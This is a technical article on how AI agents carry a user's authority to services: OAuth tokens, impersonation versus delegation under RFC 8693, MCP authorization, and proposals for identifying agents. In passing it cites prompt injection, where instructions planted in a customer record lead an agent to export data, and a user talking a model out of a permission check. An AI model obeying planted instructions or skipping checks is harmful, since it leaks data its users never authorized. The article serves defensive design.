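# Impersonation and delegation: how AI agents use a person's authority

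## How a service decides who is making a request

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then calls outside services to carry them out, such as reading someone's email or correcting a sales record. The service, which holds the data or performs the action, needs proof that the request has a person's authority, and the agent supplies that proof as a credential. Under impersonation, the credential makes the agent indistinguishable from the person, while under delegation it identifies the person and the agent separately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, draws this distinction.

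*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, uses "agent" to cover both chat assistants that call tools and automated workflows in which a model's output triggers database queries. South argues that such an agent is one more client application to the service, and that the methods web and mobile apps already use to prove their authority are a good starting point. Agents differ from ordinary software in the instructions they receive. When a person clicks "Delete" in ordinary software, the click clearly records what she wanted. An agent may receive a loosely worded sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread, and the model has to infer which actions the person meant to permit.

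Suppose Alice manages sales accounts at a company that keeps its customer records in an online database. One afternoon she tells an AI assistant to merge duplicate entries and fix the postcodes in the database, then goes home. At 02:00 the database receives a request, with a valid credential, to export the full customer list, and exports it. In the morning the company wants to know who made the request.

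### One OAuth request, step by step

The database receives only the request and its credential, so what it can determine about the requester depends on where the credential came from. The credential usually comes from OAuth, a set of rules that lets a user give an application limited access to her data at some service.

Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data typically asked for her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks of this practice. The application had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them. OAuth gives each application its own credential, an access token, and the user shares her password only with the server that checks it. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's photos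 from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

Hardt's 2012 text is still the standard. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is a draft replacement that incorporates later security advice and drops features that proved insecure. Both define the same four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here Alice. The client is the application that wants access, here the assistant. The authorization server checks who Alice is and issues tokens. The resource server is the service itself, here the customer database.

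The developer normally first registers the assistant with the authorization server and receives a client identifier (`client_id`), a string that stands for the application. The string is public, so Hardt's rules forbid accepting it alone as proof that a request comes from that application. An application on a company's own server can also use a secret to prove its identity, but one on a user's laptop generally can't, because anybody with the laptop could extract the secret.

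The request then runs as follows.

1. The assistant opens Alice's browser at the authorization server's page, passing along its `client_id`, the permissions it wants and an address for the reply.
2. The authorization server asks Alice to log in, then asks whether she agrees to the access. The assistant never sees her password.
3. Alice agrees. The authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, which works once and should expire within ten minutes.
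4. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorization server, along with its secret if it has one.
5. The authorization server checks that it issued this code to this application, and returns an access token.
6. The assistant calls the database and attaches the token to the call.
7. The database checks the token and, if it is in order, does what the call requests.

The code in step 3 keeps the token out of the browser, where it would be more exposed. The code lets the authorization server send the token directly to the application and check which application is collecting it.

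Hardt allows the authorization server to establish approval in step 2 "via other means", so consent doesn't require a screen with a button. For example, an administrator could approve the assistant in advance for a whole sales team.

Alice's part is over after step 3. The database is not involved in her login and has no contact with her afterwards. Hardt and his co-authors state in their 2026 draft that OAuth is a protocol for authorization (what a party may do) and that authentication (who a party is) needs something further. The access token represents the permission that the application received. A valid token at 02:00 is therefore good evidence that somebody with Alice's login, or an administrator, once approved the assistant's access, but it is not evidence that Alice is at her desk.

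### What the token contains

OAuth leaves the format of the token open. It can be a random string, in which case the service has to ask the authorization server what it stands for. It can also carry the information inside it, under a digital signature that the service can check without asking anyone. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardized a common signed format, and services that use it can read the token directly. Each named statement inside is a claim. The token that reached the database at 02:00 might have held these, with all values invented:

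| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the company's login server | the authorization server that issued the token |
| `sub` | `alice-4471` | the subject, meaning the party the token is about |
| `client_id` | `tidy-assistant` | the application that obtained the token |
| `aud` | the customer database | the service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `customers:read customers:write` | the permissions attached to the token |
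| `iat` | 01:30 | time of issue |
| `exp` | 02:30 | time of expiry |
| `jti` | `9f27c1` | a serial number for this one token |

Bertocci requires all of these except `scope`, which should appear whenever the application asked for particular permissions. Before acting on the token, the database must verify the signature with the authorization server's key, confirm that the token has the expected issuer and is meant for this database, and check that it has not expired. If any check fails, the database returns an error.

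A token's scope limits what the application can do. Hardt and colleagues intend a token to carry fewer privileges than the user has, so that an application that only needs to read Alice's records cannot change them. The authorization server may also grant less than the application requested. But each authorization server defines its own scope strings, and the service has to enforce them. The token doesn't specify whether `customers:read` covers looking up one customer or downloading all of them. The database's developers decided that, perhaps without much thought, when they chose which permission the export function would require. If they had required a separate permission, the database would have refused the 02:00 call with an error identifying the missing permission, and the assistant could have asked Alice for it.

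Most of the information in the token is reliable only if the right party holds it, and the ordinary design does little to ensure this. In step 6, the assistant puts the token in a header of its web request, after the word "Bearer". Jones and Hardt (2012), in the bearer-token companion to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use just as any other possessor can. If a thief copies the assistant's token from a log file, the thief's calls look the same to the database as the assistant's, including the `client_id`. Hardt and colleagues recommend, but do not require, remedies that tie a token to a cryptographic key and make the sender prove it holds the key. Without such a remedy, the token's claims describe the parties to whom the authorization server issued it but do not establish who sent it.

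A short lifetime limits the damage if a token is stolen. The sample response in Jones and Hardt gives a token one hour, while the dates in Bertocci's sample token are about eight months apart, though both are only examples. An hour would be too short for a job that runs overnight, so the authorization server may also give the assistant a refresh token in step 5. The assistant sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, to get a new access token when the old one expires. Alice does not have to do anything, so a token can be issued at 01:30, while she is asleep, based on the approval she gave the previous afternoon. The authorization server decides how long this arrangement lasts. Hardt and colleagues mention one policy that keeps a refresh token valid as long as the application uses it at least once every seven days, which could let a busy agent keep its access indefinitely.

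### Where the Model Context Protocol fits

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources, in place of a custom connector for each one. A company makes its data or tools available through an MCP server, and the AI application connects to that server as an MCP client. MCP's maintainers (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits by July.

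The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are based on OAuth. The MCP server acts as OAuth's resource server and the MCP client as OAuth's client, so the seven steps above apply nearly unchanged. These rules are optional. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the AI application should instead take its credentials from the environment, meaning the keys and settings already on the machine. Since the July revision, each MCP request also includes the client's name and version in its body. The client supplies these itself, outside the signed token, so they are useful information for a cooperative service but poor proof of the client's identity.

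Identifying the requester is harder when the MCP server is only a go-between. Suppose the assistant calls an MCP server, which then has to call the customer database. The assistant's token is addressed to the MCP server, so a database that follows Bertocci's checks will refuse it. The MCP server therefore needs another credential for the second call. The database receives only that credential, which may omit some of what the first token revealed about Alice and her assistant. South noted in 2025 that MCP had not yet fully standardized this step and that developers often relied on their own solutions.

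### What the service does with the name

The database first uses the identifier in the credential to check permissions. It looks up `alice-4471`, finds a sales manager, and allows what sales managers may do. Some authorization servers write the user's roles and groups into the token so that the database doesn't have to look them up, and Bertocci defines standard claims for this. In either case the role is Alice's, and nobody has necessarily decided what role her assistant should have.

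The service also puts the same identifier in the log entry for the request and often uses it to count requests. If each user may make 1,000 calls an hour, the assistant's calls come out of Alice's allowance, and a night of merging duplicates could lock her out of her own account. Bertocci points out that because every token in this format has a `sub` claim, a service can match incoming requests with the data it stores about that principal. A principal is any party, human or software, that a system can identify and grant permissions to. The value need not be a readable name (Bertocci's sample has `5ba552d67`), and an authorization server that wants to prevent tracking can issue a different one for each service or even for each token. For most purposes, though, the service applies the permissions of whoever appears in `sub` and records the request under that principal.

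At 02:00, the database had a valid request under Alice's identifier, which could have originated in several ways. Alice may have woken up and exported the list herself. The assistant's model may have chosen to export it as a backup before deleting duplicates. The assistant may have followed instructions planted in a customer record, an attack called prompt injection. Or a thief may have copied the token and used it without going through the assistant.

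In all four stories, `sub` could be `alice-4471`. If the credential has a `client_id`, and Alice doesn't also do her own work through the assistant, the `client_id` might rule out the first story, but it would not distinguish the other three. How much can the database determine about who made the request, and how much does that depend on the kind of credential the assistant presented?

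## Impersonation and delegation defined

The exact definitions of impersonation and delegation come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the OAuth standards, published it in January 2020.

Jones and colleagues define impersonation and delegation in terms of A, the party that acts, and B, the party whose rights A uses. Here, A is the assistant and B is Alice. When A impersonates B, A can use every right that B holds in a particular "rights context". Within those limits A is "indistinguishable from B", so a service that receives the token there treats A as B. Under delegation, A keeps "its own identity separate from B", and everyone involved understands that A is acting as B's representative.

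Impersonation applies within a "rights context", so an impersonator need not be able to do everything Alice can. For example, if the assistant's token only allows it to read the customer database, the assistant is indistinguishable from Alice when it reads customer records, but the token gives it no access to anything else. The authorization server can also limit the impersonation to a few minutes or a single use.

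"Indistinguishable" refers to the information available to the service. The authorization server may have a record that it issued the token to an assistant, but the definition doesn't require one. Impersonation in this sense doesn't imply deceit, since Alice may have asked for it. If Alice logs in at 02:00 and exports the list herself, her request is neither impersonation nor delegation, because she is acting on her own behalf.

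### How an agent obtains each kind of token

In a token exchange, a program sends the authorization server a token it already holds and asks for a different one. The request can include these fields, among others:

- `subject_token` (required) represents the party on whose behalf the program is asking, here Alice.
- `actor_token` (optional) represents the party that will act, here the agent.
- `audience` or `resource` (optional) identifies the service where the program will use the new token.
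- `scope` (optional) lists the permissions the program wants.

The authorization server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token or an error. It normally also requires the program to prove its identity. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server skips this step, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens.

Jones and colleagues give an example of each kind of exchange in their appendix. For impersonation, the program sends a subject token about `bdc@example.net` and no actor token. The new token has the same subject and identifies no one else. For delegation, the program sends a subject token about `user@example.net` and an actor token about `admin@example.net`. The new token keeps the user as its subject and adds an `act` (actor) claim that identifies the administrator. They call a token that describes both parties a composite token.

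They also state that delegation is impossible without an actor token. A delegated token has to identify the actor, but a request with only a subject token gives the server just one identity to copy into the new token, Alice's. Later work is less strict about where the actor's identity comes from. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, describes an exchange in which the agent presents its own client credential along with the user's token and receives a token with both `sub` and `act`. The server needs some verified identity for the agent, and an actor token is the standard's way to supply it. Even with an actor token, the authorization server's policy decides whether to issue a composite token.

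For Alice's assistant, the two results might look like this once decoded, with all values invented:

| Claim | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the company's login server | the company's login server |
| `aud` | the customer database | the customer database |
| `exp` | 02:30 | 02:30 |
| `scope` | `customers:read customers:write` | `customers:read customers:write` |
| `sub` | `alice-4471` | `alice-4471` |
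| `act` | (absent) | `{"sub": "tidy-agent-12"}` |

Both tokens omit `client_id`, as the examples in the standard do, although that claim can sometimes reveal the agent too.

The standard allows a service such as the database to base access decisions only on the top-level claims, meaning those outside `act`, and the current actor that `act` identifies. The database could therefore let Alice export the customer list but refuse when `tidy-agent-12` asks on her behalf. If the assistant hands the job to another agent, the new token can nest the assistant inside `act` as an earlier actor, for information only. Because the contents of `act` only identify the actor, an expiry time inside it would have no meaning, and the agent's authority lasts as long as the token does.

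### Three ways to impersonate a user

Alice could give the assistant her password, or let it operate a browser where she is already logged in. After a login, a website usually recognizes the user by a session cookie, a secret value that the browser sends with every request. The browser sends the same cookie whether Alice or the assistant clicks. Here the rights context is everything the website lets Alice do, which may include changing her password. South warns that agents that directly control visual interfaces bypass the authorization controls on services' programming interfaces. Alice never sees a consent screen for the assistant, and no scope limits what it can do.

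An agent can also reuse a token that another program obtained for the user. Suppose the company's sales dashboard holds an access token for Alice and passes it to the assistant. Her password stays secret, and the token stops working when it expires. But the assistant gets the dashboard's permissions, which may not suit its job of merging duplicates. *AI Identity* describes this practice, in which an agent replays the user's token, as impersonation. It argues that unmodified OAuth forces agents to use either this or overly broad static keys. That claim is too strong, since the ordinary seven-step flow already gives the assistant its own token with its own scope.

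Finally, the agent can obtain a fresh and narrower token that still identifies only the user, as in the main worked example in RFC 8693. A front-end service receives a request with a user's token and needs to call a second service to answer it. The front end proves its identity to the authorization server and exchanges the user's token for one meant for the second service that lasts one minute. The new token has the user as its subject and no `act` claim. The authorization server can identify the program that asked for the exchange, but the token doesn't identify that program to the second service.

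The database identifies the user as Alice in all three cases, but someone who stole her password could do far more damage than someone who stole a token that allows only one minute of read access. The phrase "the agent impersonates the user" is therefore a poor guide to how much risk she has taken on.

### Naming the agent and narrowing its permissions

Whether a token identifies the agent and how much it permits are separate choices. Suppose the database requires a permission called `customers:export` for exports, and Alice has it. Suppose also that the database logs any `act` claim it receives but has no special rules for agents. The 02:00 request then has four possible outcomes:

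| | Token carries all of Alice's permissions | Token carries only `customers:read` and `customers:write` |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifies Alice only | The export succeeds, and the log shows Alice | The export fails, and the log shows Alice |
| Token identifies Alice and the agent | The export succeeds, and the log shows both | The export fails, and the log shows both |

The permissions determine whether the customer list can leave the company, while the `act` claim affects what the company can later read in its log. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on security among agents that pass work to one another, makes the same distinction: "recording a delegation chain is not the same as attenuating it". Attenuating a chain means reducing the authority at each step.

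Delegation isn't necessarily narrower than impersonation, though the wording of RFC 8693 can suggest that it is. Jones and colleagues describe a user who delegates "some of its rights", but in their delegation example the new token has exactly the same scope as the user's token and expires about 59 minutes after the user's token does. Their one-minute token is an impersonation token. They recommend limited scopes and short lifetimes for both kinds, because either one lets a party use somebody else's rights.

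Identifying the agent makes an additional limit possible, but somebody still has to write the rule. The database can apply a rule about `tidy-agent-12` only if it can recognize that agent.

### Acting "for" someone and "quoting" them

The distinction between impersonation and delegation is older than OAuth. In the early 1990s, researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation were designing a network in which a user logged in to a workstation, which then requested her files from a server. The server had to decide how to treat a request that a machine made in a person's name. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) and *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) set out a logic for such decisions.

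Its basic statement has the form "P says s", where P is a principal and s is a request or an assertion. Three relations matter here, described below with Alice and her assistant in place of the original letters.

- `Assistant ⇒ Alice`, read "the assistant speaks for Alice", means that whatever the assistant says, the server may treat as said by Alice.
- `Assistant | Alice`, read "the assistant quoting Alice", means only that the assistant says that Alice says something.
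- `Assistant for Alice` means that the assistant is acting on behalf of Alice, who has delegated to it.

Impersonation corresponds to "speaks for". The assistant's name disappears from the request, and the server treats it as though it came from Alice. Quoting keeps both names but provides no evidence from Alice. Lampson and colleagues note that she may never have said what the assistant attributes to her, since the assistant "could be mistaken or lying".

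To get from quoting to "for", both parties have to make the same statement:

1. `Alice says (Assistant | Alice ⇒ Assistant for Alice)`
2. `Assistant | Alice says (Assistant | Alice ⇒ Assistant for Alice)`

In line 1, Alice delegates by declaring that when the assistant quotes her, its words should count as those of "Assistant for Alice". In line 2, the assistant accepts. Under one axiom of the logic, anything Alice and the quoting assistant both say also counts as said by "Assistant for Alice". Another axiom lets a principal choose who speaks for it. Together, these put the delegation into effect, and the assistant can then act for Alice by quoting her. Lampson and colleagues require the acceptance because a request from "Assistant for Alice" is meant to involve both parties, so both must consent. The assistant must also quote Alice explicitly each time, which prevents it from accidentally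 using her authority while doing its own work.

In the simplest protocol Abadi and colleagues describe, the workstation signs a message stating that Alice wants a file. The server has evidence that the workstation made this statement, but not that Alice delegated anything to it, so it should grant the request only if its access list allows that workstation to quote her. They consider this inadequate for general use. In a better protocol, Alice first signs a certificate naming the workstation as her delegate, and the workstation attaches it to later requests so the server can check the delegation.

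Once the server knows both parties, its decision can depend on both, and knowing the actor can either restrict or widen access. Abadi and colleagues give an example of each. A file server can refuse a workstation known to be malicious, even if an innocent user has logged in there. It can also let a machine read a program file that the user is allowed to run but not read, because the machine is trusted to run the program without showing her its contents.

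### Does a composite token prove consent?

A composite token is stronger than a quotation because the authorization server signs it, so the agent can't write Alice's name into it. But Alice doesn't sign it herself, so it isn't the certificate that Abadi and colleagues had in mind.

They do describe something close to it in one version of their logic, where a "delegation server", D, certifies delegations. Alice instructs D to back the assistant whenever the assistant quotes her, and "Assistant for Alice" then means that the assistant and D are both quoting Alice, written `(Assistant ∧ D) | Alice`. D doesn't have to be a real server, and they remark that a fictional one may even be preferable because it can't be attacked. An OAuth authorization server is real, and its operator decides when it will vouch for an agent, which might be on weaker grounds than the instruction from Alice that D requires.

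In a bare token exchange, the agent presents a valid token about Alice and a valid token about itself. That proves the agent's identity and shows that it has one of Alice's tokens, but not that she agreed to let this agent act for her. The agent might have received the token from her sales dashboard. RFC 8693 has an optional remedy, a claim called `may_act` that identifies a party allowed to act for the subject. In the standard's delegation example, the user's token carries a `may_act` claim for the administrator, which the authorization server can check before issuing the new token. But the issuer of Alice's token writes that claim, so it may reflect a company rule rather than her own choice.

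The authorization server can also check whether Alice's token was meant for the agent presenting it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a design in which a company's login system must make this check when it exchanges the token and adds an `act` claim for the agent. The paper reports that administrators often set the check to test for the gateway's name instead, and calls this the most common misconfiguration. A correct check would reject a token that Alice obtained for her dashboard.

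In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's draft that has not become a standard, McGuinness (2026) tries to make `act` claims consistent across systems. The draft defines delegation as requiring that the subject has authorized the actor. It then accepts any of several grounds for including `act`: a valid actor token, an `act` claim inherited from a trusted issuer, or an independent basis such as a consent record, a `may_act` claim or a policy rule. An actor token establishes who the agent is, a consent record is evidence that Alice agreed, and a policy rule may show only that her employer agreed. The database receives an `act` claim of the same form in each case, so it cannot distinguish them without information about the authorization server's practice. McGuinness leaves each organization to decide who may act for whom.

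A more direct approach is to ask the user about the particular agent. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, object that RFC 8693 has no way to obtain a user's explicit consent for an agent and doesn't specify how the agent should acquire the user's token. In their design, the application identifies the agent when it sends Alice to the authorization server, so a consent screen can show her the application, the agent and the permissions. The server ties the resulting authorization code to that agent and issues a token only if the agent proves that it is the one Alice approved. This would tie `act` much more closely to her decision, but even this draft makes the consent screen optional. The IETF's page for the proposal now lists it as no longer active.

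A composite token proves that the authorization server accepted this agent as acting for Alice. If the server asked her first, the token is also good evidence that she approved the agent, but not that she wanted the customer list exported. In the 1992 logic, a request from "Assistant for Alice" consists of a delegation plus a quotation, and the delegation doesn't make the quotation accurate. If text planted in a customer record led the assistant to export the list, the assistant has misquoted Alice, even though the delegation is valid.

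### Three borderline cases

A secretary who signs a letter "p.p." (from the Latin *per procurationem*) adds her own signature to her manager's name. The reader can see both parties and which of them signed, so this is delegation as RFC 8693 defines it. But the secretary writes the "p.p." herself, so the letter alone doesn't prove that the manager agreed. Unless the manager has separately confirmed that she may sign, the reader can only treat her as quoting the manager. If she instead uses a rubber stamp of the manager's signature, the reader sees only the manager's name, so she is impersonating the manager, even with the manager's permission.

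An administrator can open Alice's account to investigate a fault in three ways. If the support tool starts a session as Alice, the administrator is impersonating her, even if the tool keeps its own record of who used it. If the tool obtains a token with Alice as `sub` and the administrator in `act`, as in Jones and colleagues' sample, the database can distinguish the two people. The token then has the form of delegation, but Alice may have delegated nothing and may not know that anyone is looking. The administrator's authority comes from the company, so it is hard to call the administrator her representative. If the administrator reads Alice's records under an administrator's account and permissions, that is neither impersonation nor delegation.

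A scheduled script is harder to classify. Suppose Alice writes one to merge duplicates every night, using a token saved from her own login. The token identifies only Alice to the database, which suggests impersonation, but the definition requires two principals, and it isn't obvious that the script is one. Lampson and colleagues treat a program as a role that its user adopts. They would write `Alice as NightlyMerge`, a principal with less authority than Alice, much as a system manager might do everyday work without administrator powers. On that view, the script is Alice acting with restricted authority, and no second party is involved.

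They also considered jobs that keep running after the user logs out. Delegations in their system lasted about 30 minutes before the delegate had to ask for renewal, and an overnight job could not get one after Alice had gone home. They suggested an always-available program that would renew these jobs' credentials and let the user choose which jobs to keep running, but they did not work out the details. An OAuth refresh token also lets an overnight job get new credentials, but the job itself holds the token instead of relying on a separate program.

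An AI assistant doing the same nightly work fits the idea of a role less well. Lampson and colleagues use "program" to mean something that obeys a specification. Alice can read her script and know what it will do at 02:00, while the assistant chooses its steps depending on what it reads in the customer records. This is a reason to treat the assistant as a second party with its own name, even when it runs on the same schedule and with the same permissions as the script.

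## Other ways to name the agent: application identifiers, agent accounts and signed delegations

In the opening example, the token that reached the customer database at 02:00 had a `client_id` claim of `tidy-assistant`. If that string already identifies Alice's assistant, the database can distinguish the assistant from Alice without an `act` claim, and composite tokens may be unnecessary. Engineers on the IETF's OAuth mailing list disagree about this. Other designs give the agent its own account, so that its name appears in `sub`, or name the agent in a separate token that the user signs.

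### Is an agent simply a client?

In March 2026, Tim Uzua of GudLab wrote to the OAuth mailing list to propose a new signed token for AI agents. Uzua argued that existing standards don't establish which agent is making a request, who is accountable for it, or what it may do. Warren, another participant, replied that OAuth already handles this with clients that hold credentials.

Warren identified the agent with the OAuth client ("agent = client"). On accountability, Warren noted that a client's registration or metadata can include a web address that leads back to its owner. Warren agreed that OAuth doesn't settle what the agent may do, because a token carries an identity and some claims, but permissions can change after the authorization server issues it. Scopes cover only a small share of cases. Warren asked Uzua to remove whatever OAuth already solves, because repeating it would confuse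 people about how to use OAuth.

Warren's short email leaves out some arguments for this view. Bertocci's token format already requires both `sub` and `client_id`, so a database that receives `alice-4471` together with `tidy-assistant` can distinguish the assistant's requests from those Alice makes through the company's ordinary sales software. It can log both names and refuse exports when they appear together. Under RFC 8693's definition, this is already delegation because the assistant keeps an identity separate from Alice's. A second name for the same program would add another field that developers could fill in incorrectly. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) takes a similar approach, using existing OAuth mechanisms to identify the agent and obtain the user's consent, with no new token claims.

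McGuinness calls the practice "implicit delegation", because the service infers who is acting from the client's identity. The Actor Profile draft appeared at the end of April 2026, after Warren's exchange with Uzua. It lists three situations in which the inference fails: several agents may share one registration, a request may pass through an intermediary, or a token may cross from one organization to another. McGuinness therefore uses `client_id` only for the registered application and `act.sub` to identify the actor.

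McGuinness's draft describes `client_id` and a similar claim, `azp`, as "OAuth client identifiers, not actor identifiers", and forbids servers from assuming that the client is the actor merely because no other credential identifies one. Since two companies could each have an agent called `tidy-agent-12`, the draft also pairs the actor's name with `act.iss`, the issuer whose system the name belongs to.

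In a blog post, McGuinness explains the dispute in terms of the difference between a registered application and a running instance of it. A container that started 90 seconds ago is an instance, and so is the copy of a desktop program on Alice's laptop. The problem is older than AI agents. Microsoft's Office programs use a small set of registrations across millions of devices, and Microsoft tells the devices apart with its own signals. This gives Warren's side some support, since large companies have managed with application-level names for years. McGuinness objects that services outside the vendor's systems can't use such private fixes.

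### Testing `client_id` on four assistants

Warren is right if Alice's company runs the assistant on its own server, under one registration, with a secret that no other program holds. In that case, `tidy-assistant` identifies the agent, and an `act` claim with the same name would add little. If Alice also edits records by hand in the assistant's window, a second registration could distinguish her clicks from the agent's calls.

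Identifying the agent is harder when a vendor runs thousands of agents under one registration. McGuinness describes a hypothetical breach in which an agent called `planner-agent`, acting for Alice with a valid token, copies 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The log shows Alice, `planner-agent` and a permission she approved, but not which of the vendor's running agents made the call or whether another agent started it.

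When a token issued under such a registration also identifies a user, `sub` narrows the search to agents working for Alice. The complaint in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) that "every agent session collapses into one identity" therefore overstates the problem for these tokens. Alice may still have had several agents running at once. The token's serial number could narrow the search to one session if the vendor recorded which session received each token, but the database's owner would depend on the vendor's records.

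McGuinness proposes that an "agent attester" issue an identifier for each running agent. The agent presents signed evidence of that identifier when it requests a token, and the authorization server copies the identifier into `act.sub`, or into `sub` if the agent is acting as itself. The identifier stays the same when the agent changes its cryptographic key, and the attester must not reassign it to another agent while an investigator might still need it. Optional claims can describe the agent's platform and main model, although the agent may send some of its work to other models. Once a client has registered for the scheme, its agents must normally present this evidence to get a new token, so that they can't escape attribution by omitting it. The attester is typically the vendor's own control system, so the database still relies on the vendor to identify each agent correctly.

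McGuinness calculates that if the vendor registered every agent as a client, 1,000 agents that each started five short-lived helpers a day would create about 1.8 million registrations a year. The calculation assumes that the authorization server stores a record for each client, which newer methods can avoid. Services would also struggle to write a rule for the whole application if its agents had thousands of unrelated identifiers.

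The third case is a client new to the authorization server. MCP is moving toward letting any client connect to any server, so developers can't register with every server in advance. With Dynamic Client Registration, a program sends its name, logo and reply address to an open endpoint and immediately receives a `client_id`. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, points out that anyone can do this and that the server can't verify the name or logo. An attacker can copy both from a real application, and the user will see an identical consent screen. Warren's link back to the owner is then whatever the program's developer chose to write.

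Self-registration can also give one agent many names. Parecki explains that programs tend to register again at every login because they have no reliable way to check whether a server has deleted their old registration. One agent could then look like dozens of different agents in a log sorted by `client_id`.

Warren also mentioned a better alternative, the Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD). *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) makes the `client_id` a web address where the authorization server finds a description of the client. The address at least connects the client to whoever controls that website. CIMD also removes the need for a stored registration, which weakens McGuinness's objection about numbers, though somebody would still have to publish a description for every short-lived helper. Parecki lists desktop applications among the problems that CIMD does not solve.

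An `act` claim doesn't solve the problem of anonymous clients either. In McGuinness's scheme, the client's metadata lists the issuers that may vouch for its running agents. McGuinness concedes that a compromised registration process could let a malicious issuer onto that list. An impostor that can write its own metadata can also choose who vouches for it, if the authorization server accepts that metadata without further checks.

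Finally, suppose the assistant corrects postcodes while a sub-agent it started searches for duplicates. If both run under `tidy-assistant`, the database can't detect the sub-agent. If the sub-agent has its own registration and exchanges the assistant's token for a new one, `client_id` can identify the sub-agent but no longer the assistant, because the claim holds only one name. Nested `act` claims can hold both. Under the agent-instance draft, each agent in the chain must present its own evidence to the authorization server, so no agent is included in the chain solely because another agent named it.

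Warren's equation therefore holds if a company registers each agent separately and each agent can prove its identity. The database can't check these conditions from the token, because `client_id` has the same form for a carefully registered assistant as for a program that has just made up its own name.

### Giving the agent its own account

An agent can also have its own account at the service, much as an employee does. OAuth's client credentials flow supports this. The application proves its own identity to the authorization server and receives a token, with no user or consent screen involved. The token's `sub` is `tidy-agent-12`, and Alice doesn't appear in it. The agent is using its own rights, so this is neither impersonation nor delegation in the sense of RFC 8693.

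The company can then choose permissions to suit the job. It might let the agent merge records, which no salesperson may do, but not export them, as Alice can. The job doesn't depend on her login, so it can continue after she changes her password or moves to another department. This suits work that belongs to the company more than to any one employee, such as cleaning up the database every night.

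The drawback is that an agent working for several people can show one of them data that person isn't allowed to see. Suppose Bob, a colleague of Alice's, is allowed to see only customers in the north, while the agent's account can read every record. Bob asks the agent for a list of southern customers. The database checks the permissions of `tidy-agent-12`, which is allowed to read those records, and returns them. To prevent this, the agent's software has to check Bob's permissions, and it should do so outside the language model, because Bob might be able to persuade the model to skip the check.

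The database's log will also show `tidy-agent-12` for everyone's requests. The agent could add "requested by Bob" to each one, but it would only be quoting him, in the terms of Lampson and colleagues. It is more reliable for the platform that runs the agent to record who logged in and which job they started, where the model can't alter the entry. Somebody then has to match the platform's record with the database's log.

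Creating an account for each agent by hand is slow. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), an exploratory draft whose five authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity, proposes a way to avoid this. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software with its own identity. An administrator configures the service's authorization server once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform then signs a statement identifying a particular agent, and the server doesn't reject that agent merely because it is new. The service's own policy still determines what the agent can access.

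Like Dynamic Client Registration, this lets an unfamiliar agent connect without individual setup, but here a platform that the administrator trusts vouches for the agent's name. Campbell and coauthors do not cover access on behalf of a user. They intend their method to work alongside delegation schemes in which the agent is the actor, so the same identifier could appear in `sub` for the nightly cleanup and in `act` when Alice asks for something.

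A company can use different arrangements for different parts of an agent's work. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent, built with Google's tools, whose developers choose an arrangement for each server. The agent queries one system with a token issued on behalf of the employee, and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The backend sends email after approval.

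### A delegation that the user signs

With a composite token, the service relies on the authorization server's judgment that Alice authorized the agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that she sign the delegation herself. Their design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets an application learn who has logged in. It uses three tokens:

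- The user's ID token describes Alice. Her login provider signs it, as it already does for ordinary logins.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorizes this agent to act for Alice, and she signs it. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by a hash (a short digital fingerprint), and should include conditions such as an expiry time. It can also list limits on the agent or summarize its goal.

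Alice logs in to the provider, registers the agent there, and issues the delegation token. Before granting access, the service checks that this token refers to a valid user token and a properly issued agent token.

The agent ID token can hold more useful information than a name, such as the agent's limits. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as the doctor and gives it a full record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat that the diagnosis didn't use the whole record. If the agent's credentials had described its limits, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

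The delegation token carries the user's own signature, like the certificate in Abadi and colleagues' better protocol, so it is better evidence of Alice's consent than an `act` claim. South and colleagues want the signature to ensure that the user "knowingly granted" the listed privileges, but it shows only that somebody used her key. Few people manage signing keys themselves. If the agent's vendor held Alice's key and signed whenever she clicked "Continue", the signature would be about as good as the vendor's record of that click. South and colleagues also suggest that a vendor could register a new agent automatically in the background. This would be convenient, but Alice would be even less likely to notice what she was authorizing.

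South and colleagues consider an alternative based on verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a service can check without always relying on one central login provider. The holder can disclose only the facts a service needs. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens, and verifiable credentials would need more work to match it at scale. They expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

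### Asking the user about a named agent

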